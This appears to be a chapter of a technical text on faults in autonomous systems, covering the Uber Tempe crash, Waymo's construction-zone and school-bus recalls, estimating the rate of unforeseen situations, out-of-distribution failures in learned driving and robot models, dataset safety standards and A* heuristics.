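On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from the data it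 recorded.

To predict where an object would go, the system first classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a typical goal, such as following its lane, and combined this with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the history and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the system could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

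The woman never received that label. The software's view of her changed as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the neighbouring lane and stationary, alternating |
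| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her from about 350 feet away, and her successive positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding them. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software also applied the goal associated with that label, which for vehicles and bicycles was usually to follow their lane.

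At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer round her. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and it classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber had defined as one that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. The system then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun.

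When the second was up, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften a collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact at 39 mph.

The late recognition of the hazard probably did more damage than the much-discussed delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits, it would still have hit her at about 30 mph. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake without delay even when braking can only reduce the force of an impact. In Uber's simulation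 of the crash, the newer software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that the design did not account for jaywalkers, although operators met them routinely and Uber's training course prepared operators for them. It seems that people at Uber had imagined the situation but that it never reached the software's design. The investigators did not establish why. Someone may have postponed it, or the people who trained operators may never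 have discussed it with the people who wrote the prediction code.

### Does an unforeseen situation count as a fault?

One way to apply the LAAS group's distinction between fault tolerance and robustness to missing situations is to check whether the specification lists the situation. A system that cannot handle a listed situation has a fault, while one that cannot handle a situation nobody foresaw only lacks robustness.

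There is a good case for this rule. It gives testers something definite to check before deployment, whereas after an accident almost any situation seems foreseeable. It also matches what developers can do, since they can write and test a procedure for a situation on their list but can prepare for the rest only in general ways, such as having the machine stop and ask for help. And if no list of exceptions can be complete, it seems unfair to call every omission a defect.

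The problem with this rule is that developers usually write the specification themselves and can make it narrow. Deleting the line about jaywalkers would reclassify a faulty car as a fault-free car that lacks robustness, but pedestrians would be in just as much danger. The rule also fails to distinguish situations that nobody foresaw from those that nobody specified. Jaywalkers in Tempe were foreseen but not specified. Judging a system by its intended function, as Avižienis and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

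A narrow specification seems acceptable only if the system, or someone supervising it, can recognise the boundary in time and stay within it. Uber did not test in heavy rain or on accumulated snow, and its software would not engage away from roads the company had mapped. The map restriction was reasonable because the car could tell where the mapped roads ended and the software enforced the limit. No car can enforce a limit that excludes jaywalkers, because it doesn't control who steps into the road.

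Uber could have answered that the operator filled this role. The specification to examine would then be the one for the car and operator together, which depended on a person watching a mostly reliable machine for hours. The NTSB reviewed the research on this kind of monitoring and concluded that people are very poor at it.

A fairer test would be whether a competent developer could have foreseen the situation with the information available at the time. Hindsight can still bias this judgment, but documents that predate the accident limit the bias. A training course that covers jaywalkers is strong evidence that the company could have foreseen them, so the gap in Uber's software was a fault. Some situations truly could not have been foreseen, and the robustness label is fair for those.

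### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate how often situations they have missed will come up, even though they can't list those situations. Two simple methods for doing this use only a record of past operation.

The rule of three applies when an event has never happened. If the event has probability *p* on every trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

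*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true probability were any higher, *n* trials without an event would occur less than 5% of the time. After 300 trials without an event, the bound is 1%. Showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a death.

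Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. Company records for the preceding 18 months, summarised by the NTSB, list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites, and in none of them did a test car hit a person. If none of the 50,000 trips involved a collision with a pedestrian, the rule of three shows that the record was still compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 50,000, or about one such collision in 16,700 trips.

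Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent, the event has the same probability in each, someone notices it whenever it happens, and future trials resemble past ones. The Tempe trips probably did not meet the last condition. Uber had two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then one, so many of the earlier trips had a safeguard that the later ones lacked. The software was also still under development.

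The Good-Turing estimate deals with variety. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it out of their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company sorts 1,000 encounters on the road into types and finds 40 types that occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

40 / 1,000 = 4%

An encounter picked at random from the 1,000 in the log has a 4% chance of being one of the 40 whose type appears only once. Without that encounter, the other 999 would contain no example of its type. If the next encounter resembles one drawn at random from the log, it has about the same chance of being a new type. With this much data, the figure could easily be off by a percentage point or two.

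Like the rule of three, the estimate assumes that encounters are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. A log from Phoenix in summer is a poor guide to how much will be new in a northern winter. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts encounters. If it records every person on the road as "pedestrian", the first jaywalker doesn't count as new. Uber's label "other" would have had a similar effect, because no strange object after the first would have counted as new.

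The estimate also does not distinguish harmless new types from dangerous ones. If one new type in a hundred were dangerous, a car would meet a new danger about once in 2,500 encounters, but the log contains no information about that fraction. To find it, someone has to examine the new cases or wait for them to cause trouble.

### Waymo and closed construction zones

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is Waymo's account of the recall, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

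In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including some to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June and had installed new software in every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

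The report attributes the defect to the car giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These faults differ because a car that does not recognise the zone never starts its procedure for handling one, while a car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid another hazard has ranked the dangers badly. (In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, the car detected the hazard but might only slow down.) The Phoenix account mentions only a failure of recognition. For the Bay Area cars, the report leaves both explanations open and does not identify the other hazards.

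Construction zones are common, so the developers had surely imagined them, but they seem to have missed some of the forms a closure can take. The changes made after April targeted closures, yet the May incidents still happened, perhaps because cones beside an open lane look very different from a sign at a ramp. This is an interpretation, since the report doesn't explain why the earlier changes were not enough.

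Waymo's remedy improves recognition and gives construction zones a higher priority. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one. This last change looks the most useful for forms of closure that nobody has yet described, because the car no longer has to identify the closure with certainty before slowing down. It presumably also causes some unnecessary slowing on open freeways.

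### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped for such a bus, then drove round its front and past the stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation based on this one incident. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened already. Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, written by an NHTSA official to Waymo, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents by late November.

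Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for the buses. But the software also had features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. It could determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and make the car drive on. These features had been there for some time, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

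The developers had covered school buses with two different rules, each of which makes sense alone. They had apparently not decided what a car should do when it was required to wait for a bus and its software also classified it as blocking that bus. In the terms used for the rover, this looks like a dormant fault that became active when an update to another part of the software made that combination more common.

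The episode also shows how quickly a reassuring record can become outdated. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and by Waymo's account this behaviour had never occurred. The rule of three would have put its rate below 3 per 100 million miles. Between 25 September and 14 November, Waymo's cars received 12 citations that the company linked to the behaviour, during roughly 14 million miles of driving, a rate almost thirty times the bound. The bound no longer applied because the August release had changed the system. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, since a car can meet a stopped school bus only when schools are open.

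### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Waymo installed its fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the Austin school district's objection that five violations had occurred after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not yet have received it.

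A more informative case occurred on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

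The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but on the facts so far, this does not look like the defect that Waymo had recalled. The car waited for an answer and received a false one. That makes it a run-time fault, in which false information entered the car's operational state from outside. There may also be a design fault if the software accepted one person's answer over its own camera data, but the preliminary report doesn't include how the software weighed the two.

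In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency reported that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. The query will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. The total number of incidents is not public.

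Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, but the period since includes about nine months of school. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 21 after it, most would have come afterwards, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about three quarters. The fleet's size and mileage would matter too. The majority does show that cars with the fix kept passing stopped buses, whether because the original fault survived or because other faults, like the wrong answer in January, took its place.

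Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first case that Waymo traced to the defect. We would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met since March to calculate even an upper bound on the citation rate with the rule of three.

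## Missing training examples

When a developer leaves something out of a domain model, the planner may find no plan or may treat a blocked road as clear. A trained network still produces an output for a situation missing from its training examples, because its arithmetic works on any input of the right size. It extrapolates, applying the patterns it learned from its examples to a case unlike any of them. The output usually looks no different from one backed by thousands of examples.

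### A closed set of labels

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns a raw score *z* for each category into a probability:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a car's classifier has three labels, vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, and a sofa has fallen onto the road. The network gives the sofa scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax exponentiates these to 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0 and divides each by their sum, 58.3, which gives "vehicle" a probability of about 94%. The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, with no share for "none of these", so the 94% means only that "vehicle" scored much higher than the other two labels.

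*GIM* (2020) demonstrates this with a network trained on three groups of points. When given points from a fourth group, the network confidently assigned them to one of the original three.

Confidence can increase with distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves this for a common type of network, whose output consists of linear pieces. Far enough from the data in any direction, only one piece applies, and the scores generally keep growing with distance. If the sofa's scores doubled to 8, 2 and 0, the probability of "vehicle" would rise to 99.7%.

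Softmax confidence still has modest success at picking out unfamiliar inputs, as Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They found that its failures come less from extrapolation than from overlap, where the network's final layer represents an unfamiliar object in almost the same way as a familiar one. For example, if that layer represents a sofa much like a vehicle, the sofa gets about the same confidence score as a vehicle would.

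Adding a label for everything else works only if the network has examples to learn it from and the rest of the software can handle it sensibly. Uber's test car in Tempe had such a label, "other", but its software had no sensible way to handle it.

### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Recordings of careful drivers contain very few examples of a car drifting out of its lane. If the network makes a small steering mistake, the car can end up in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where the network is more likely to make another mistake.

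*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how much harm this can do. Let ε be the network's average chance of a mistake per step in the situations the expert encounters, and let *T* be the number of steps in a run. With ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, the network would make *T*ε = 0.1 mistakes per run on average if its mistakes did not affect the situations it met later.

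In the worst case, one mistake makes every later action wrong as well. Suppose the chance of a mistake averages ε = 0.0001 per step over *T* = 1,000 steps, and all the risk is in the first step. That step then has a 10% chance of a mistake, which would make all 1,000 actions wrong. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, or *T*²ε. If the risk is spread evenly, the expected number is about 50. The general bound is therefore of order *T*²ε, and no better one is possible without further assumptions.

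Ross and colleagues' remedy is the DAgger ("dataset aggregation") algorithm. The developers first train a network on the expert's recordings. They then let the network act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the dataset and retrain the network on the full dataset. After several rounds, the dataset includes the situations that the network's own mistakes lead to.

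If the resulting network has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most *uT*ε. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts correctly from then on. When the cost is the number of mistakes, *u* is at most 1, and the bound in the example falls from 100 to 0.1. DAgger can teach a car to return to its lane, but if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, such as driving off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is then no better than the original.

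The method also requires an expert who can label unfamiliar situations and a setting where a half-trained network can make mistakes safely. Ross and colleagues used two video games as that setting. The expert can take some of the actions during early rounds, which reduces the number of bad situations but doesn't make the method suitable for public roads.

Robots face a harder version of the problem, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when disturbances to the system die out on their own and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. Their proof uses two systems for which the expert's recordings look the same. A correction that steadies one system destabilises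 the other, so any simple imitator will be wrong about at least one. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy (a rule that maps situations to actions).

This result does not apply to every system that learns by imitation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew much less when the network committed to four or eight actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. They also proved that plain imitation works if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. For discrete actions, such as choosing the next word, errors grow far more slowly, and under some conditions longer tasks do not increase them.

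### Overestimated actions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of copying an expert. Many methods train a network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. In the offline version, the system learns from a fixed log and cannot try anything out. For each step in the log, a standard method called Q-learning moves the estimate towards

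*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum is over all possible next actions *a′*, including actions that never occur in the log.

Suppose a delivery robot is at the top of a ramp. In every recorded run it went down slowly, which has a value of 10. Going down at full speed would tip it over and has a true value of −50, but the network estimates 14 because it learned on flat ground that faster is better. The maximum is then 14, so with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the step that leads to the ramp gets a value of 12.6 instead of 9. The false estimate therefore makes the robot more likely to go to the ramp, as well as making it speed down.

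Estimates for untried actions may be too low as often as they are too high, but taking the maximum tends to select the high ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the method then spreads the error backwards to earlier states. A planner selects actions with missing preconditions in much the same way. A robot that could practise would try the fast descent, fall over and correct its estimate, but a robot learning offline cannot make that correction.

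Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained new agents without letting them act, using three kinds of data:

- a varied log of a million steps from another agent's training, with a lot of random exploration
- the steps of an agent that was still learning, which both agents trained on at the same time
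- a million steps from an agent that had already learned to hop

In all three cases, the new agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second case is the most striking because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, and differed mainly in that only one of them chose the actions. With the expert data, the new agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn.

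Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy has a second network propose actions similar to those in the log, and the system picks the best of these. This keeps the system away from actions it has no evidence about, but it also rules out good actions that nobody tried. Researchers are still studying the problem. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined datasets in which recorded actions averaged about 60% to 80% of the maximum possible size, while the actions with the highest estimated values were almost always at the edge of the feasible range.

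### Absent, rare, mislabelled and unrepresentative examples

A pedestrian detector may miss people in wheelchairs because its training images contain no wheelchairs, or only a few. If there are none, someone has to notice the gap and collect some. If 100 images in a million show a wheelchair, a network that gets all 100 wrong can still be 99.99% accurate, so developers may have to give those images extra weight in training.

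Annotators may also have labelled wheelchair users as bicycles. The network then learns the mistake, and more images from the same annotators will reinforce it. Or the training set may contain thousands of correctly labelled wheelchairs, all photographed outside one hospital in daylight. The network may then have learned to recognise wheelchairs by the hospital entrance, and the developers need images from other places.

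An engineer can find rare and mislabelled examples by searching the dataset, but has to compare it with the places where the system will operate to discover that examples are missing or unrepresentative.

### Moving a robot's camera

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test scenes are very similar to their training examples.

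*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks the same but changed the conditions in seven ways. It tested ten models, some of them variants of one another. The table shows success rates for four of the models under four of the changes.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
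| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π₀-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |

Changes in appearance generally reduced performance less than changes in geometry. Several models performed well with extra objects in the scene but failed when the target object was in a new position, which suggests that they had memorised where to reach.

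Some models had also learned to ignore the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. This is probably because each training scene nearly always came with the same task, so models were rarely penalised for ignoring the words. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reported a similar collapse when objects moved or tasks changed slightly, in models that passed the standard test more than 90% of the time.

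Later models have improved, but more for some changes in conditions than for others. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model whose success rate falls by less than two percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changes, but is only 9.8% when the camera moves. The method in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raised the success rate from 80.2% to 88.4% when the camera was moved, but by only 0.3 percentage points when the arm started in a different position.

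Standard scores are also a poor guide to which model will perform best under changed conditions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six open models. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best standard score but averaged 73.9% under changed conditions. OpenPI averaged 85.3%, although several models had beaten it on the standard test.

The largest of these experiments, *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changed only the robot's hardware and set-up. It tested nine models on 11 kinds of change, including a twisted camera mount, worn gripper pads and a controller running at the wrong speed, each at five levels of severity. There were 881,500 simulated attempts in total. For the eight models tested on all the tasks, average success fell from 93.2% with the normal set-up to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe.

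Cui and colleagues checked that the tasks could be solved under every condition, either by one of the models or by a controller that was told about the change, so the low scores do not come from impossible tasks. But the tests used one simulated arm and changed one thing at a time, whereas a real robot may have a loose camera and worn pads at once. A real robot's owner can also recalibrate it.

### Unfamiliar roads

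An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a planned path. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out that tests in the popular driving simulator CARLA often reuse scenarios from training, so a model can pass by memorising them. They built 100 pairs of routes. In each pair, one route contains a familiar scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one unfamiliar change. The changes are of 17 kinds, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

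The success rates of all seven learned models fell on the changed routes, by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar ones. The success rate of a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's own data fell by only 1.8%, which shows that the changed routes are drivable. It doesn't show that rules generalise better, because the researchers had extended the rules to cover the new scenarios.

The results on particular scenarios suggest that the models had learned something narrower than a general idea of an obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored these scenarios out of 100, combining route success with driving quality. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at standard construction sites, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in the road. The model receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it could not have missed the sign, and the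 fault must lie in how it used the information.

Another model, TransFuser++, has a laser scanner as well as a camera, but it failed to detect large, unfamiliar obstacles that were clearly visible in the scanner's data. The scores of the four strongest models all dropped from about 100 to 0 when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the road.

The closed set of labels also affected how models responded to animals. Two models were more likely to react properly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look something like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. One model drew its "pedestrian" box around the animal's legs.

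The models did much better when they only had to slow down for something unusual-looking ahead. The four strongest lost an average of 7.2% of their score in these scenarios, compared with 53.6% in scenarios that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. Their braking apparently generalised, but they tended to keep following the lane when they had no example of what to do.

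### Whether pretraining fills the gaps

Developers of many recent systems start with a large model pretrained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on driving or robot data. The internet has many pictures of crocodiles and sofas, so a pretrained model may recognise them even if they never appear in the driving data.

There is good evidence that broad training helps. Pearce and colleagues found that pretraining reduced the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. π₀.₅, a robot model designed to generalise to new settings, had the highest average success in Cui and colleagues' tests. It also scored 38% on one group of *LIBERO-PRO* tasks with moved objects, where two older models scored zero.

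But the remaining gaps are often in the link between what a system sees and what it should do, and internet images aren't paired with steering commands. SimLingo, a driving model built on a pretrained vision-language model, completed 79.3% of the familiar *Fail2Drive* routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, one of the largest drops. When people were walking along its lane, it hit them in 87% of cases, and its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that was not there. Orion, which also includes a language model, had the smallest drop but completed only 52% of the familiar routes. These models differ in many ways besides pretraining, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

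The models in these tests are also research systems with far less driving data than commercial ones. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tesla has collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. That much driving would include many situations that are missing from smaller datasets. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles would appear about 90 times, though someone would still have to find those cases and label them correctly.

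Pretraining and huge datasets have probably removed many of the simpler gaps, especially in recognising objects. The argument that they close every gap is weak, because the remaining situations have the fewest examples of a correct response.

### From advice against learning to safety standards

In 2005 Lussier and colleagues advised against using learning in critical systems. Developers have since put learned components into many cars, including Waymo's driverless taxis.

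Abbaspour and colleagues describe how companies improve their models with driving data from these cars. Software flags likely mistakes in the field, annotators relabel them, and developers retrain the model and redeploy it. Like DAgger, this process uses data from situations that the system's own driving leads to. It can fix only the gaps that a car has already encountered and that a person or software has noticed.

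ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out how carmakers should manage risks from AI in mass-produced vehicles. It treats the dataset as a safety-related product with its own requirements, design, tests and maintenance. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains, developers should be able to trace every AI safety requirement to the dataset requirements that support it, and back again. For example, if a car must detect pedestrians at night, the dataset's specification must require examples of pedestrians at night.

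The specification also lists properties that a dataset should have. Completeness means that the data cover the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and representativeness means that they reflect those conditions in the right proportions. Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test data. If developers split alternate frames of one video between the two sets, the network is tested on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two road-mapping datasets in which the same places appear in both the training and test data. Measured performance dropped significantly when the two sets covered separate places.

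*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a limit of ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. According to the paper, nobody has yet done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.

Aviation is moving more slowly. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Its *MLEAP final deliverable*, which summarises a research project on approving machine learning, examines methods for checking that data are complete and representative. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing joint guidelines for learned components in aircraft. In August 2025 they aimed to publish them in June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE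 lists a separate analysis of the guidelines' gaps on reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

### Measuring coverage

Developers usually measure how well a dataset covers the world by choosing attributes, such as weather, lighting and road type, listing the possible values of each, and counting the examples for every value or combination of values. Safety analysts can look for missing entries by applying prompts such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement. Applying "no", for instance, might reveal that the dataset has no examples of pedestrians at night.

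Twelve attributes with four values each give 16,777,216 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 images can include at most 0.06% of them. Pairwise coverage, which NASA's testers used for the Remote Agent, requires only 1,056 pairs of values, but a dataset that includes them all may still have no cyclist in fog at night, which is a combination of three values.

Developers can also compare a network's internal representations of training images and field images, looking for field images that have no close neighbours in the training data. This can reveal differences that nobody thought to list. But if the network represents a sofa in the same way as a vehicle, the sofa will seem well covered.

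Some dataset requirements specify only quantity. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset that must contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. Ten thousand annotated images of an empty motorway would meet this requirement. A real specification would have other requirements, but each would still describe something its writers had thought of.

Even a well-chosen attribute can fail to capture the feature a network relies on. A dataset with thousands of construction sites, in every kind of weather, would cover the attribute "construction site" well. But if every site had cones, the developers would have no reason to record cones separately, and a model like PlanT 2.0 could learn to steer around the cones instead of the obstruction.

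Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had the same architecture but further training on the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, which include moved cameras. The extra training raised average success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the camera was in a new position, and from 70.1% to 86.7% when it pointed in a new direction. When the camera's calibration was off, so that every movement went in a slightly wrong direction, success was about the same with the extra training (66.3%) as without it (67.3%). The images looked normal in that test, and none of the seven kinds of change in the extra training covered calibration errors.

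## Faulty heuristics, costs and thresholds

A planner with a complete and accurate domain model can still choose badly if the choice criterion it uses to rank its options is faulty. The criterion may be a heuristic that guides the search, a cost function that adds up the drawbacks of each option, a threshold or a rule. Mistakes in a criterion can be hard to identify, because a value such as a 1,000-point penalty for a collision isn't a measurement that an engineer could check.

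### How A* search uses an estimate

Decision components need heuristics because the number of possible plans soon becomes too large to check them all. A heuristic *h*(*s*) estimates the cost of getting from state *s* to the goal. A* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm published in 1968, combines this estimate with the cost already incurred:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *g*(*s*) is the lowest cost of any path to *s* found so far. At each step, A* takes the waiting state with the lowest *f* and expands it, which means generating every state that one action can reach from it. It stops when the state it takes is the goal.

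Suppose a robot at S can reach its goal G through A or B. The route S-A-G costs 1 + 3 = 4, and S-B-G costs 2 + 4 = 6. The heuristic value is 3 for B and 0 for G. The table shows the search with the correct heuristic value for A (3) and with a faulty one (6).

| | *h*(A) = 3 | *h*(A) = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| After expanding S | *f*(A) = 1 + 3 = 4; *f*(B) = 2 + 3 = 5 | *f*(A) = 1 + 6 = 7; *f*(B) = 2 + 3 = 5 |
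| Expanded next | A, which reaches G at a cost of 4 | B, which reaches G at a cost of 6 |
| Now waiting | *f*(G) = 4; *f*(B) = 5 | *f*(G) = 6; *f*(A) = 7 |
| Route returned | S-A-G, cost 4 | S-B-G, cost 6 |

Every road and cost in the model is correct, but the faulty heuristic value makes A* return the route through B before expanding A. The resulting plan works, so a plan validator would accept it.

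This fault can also lie dormant. A value of 4 for A would also be too high, but *f*(A) would then be 5, so A* would expand A before accepting the route through B, which costs 6. If the route through B cost 8, even the faulty value of 6 would do no harm.

### Admissibility

A heuristic is admissible if *h*(*s*) never overestimates the cost of the lowest-cost plan from any state *s*. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a lowest-cost plan if one exists. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a plan that costs 6 when another costs 4. Some state on the lower-cost plan must still be waiting to be expanded, and its *f* is at most 4 because *h* does not overestimate. A* would therefore have expanded that state first.

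Underestimates only make the search slower. A heuristic that is zero everywhere is admissible, but it gives the search no guidance. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains that admissible heuristics with higher values generally rule out more of the search. Designers therefore have a reason to raise their estimates towards the true cost, where a small overestimate breaks the guarantee of an optimal solution.

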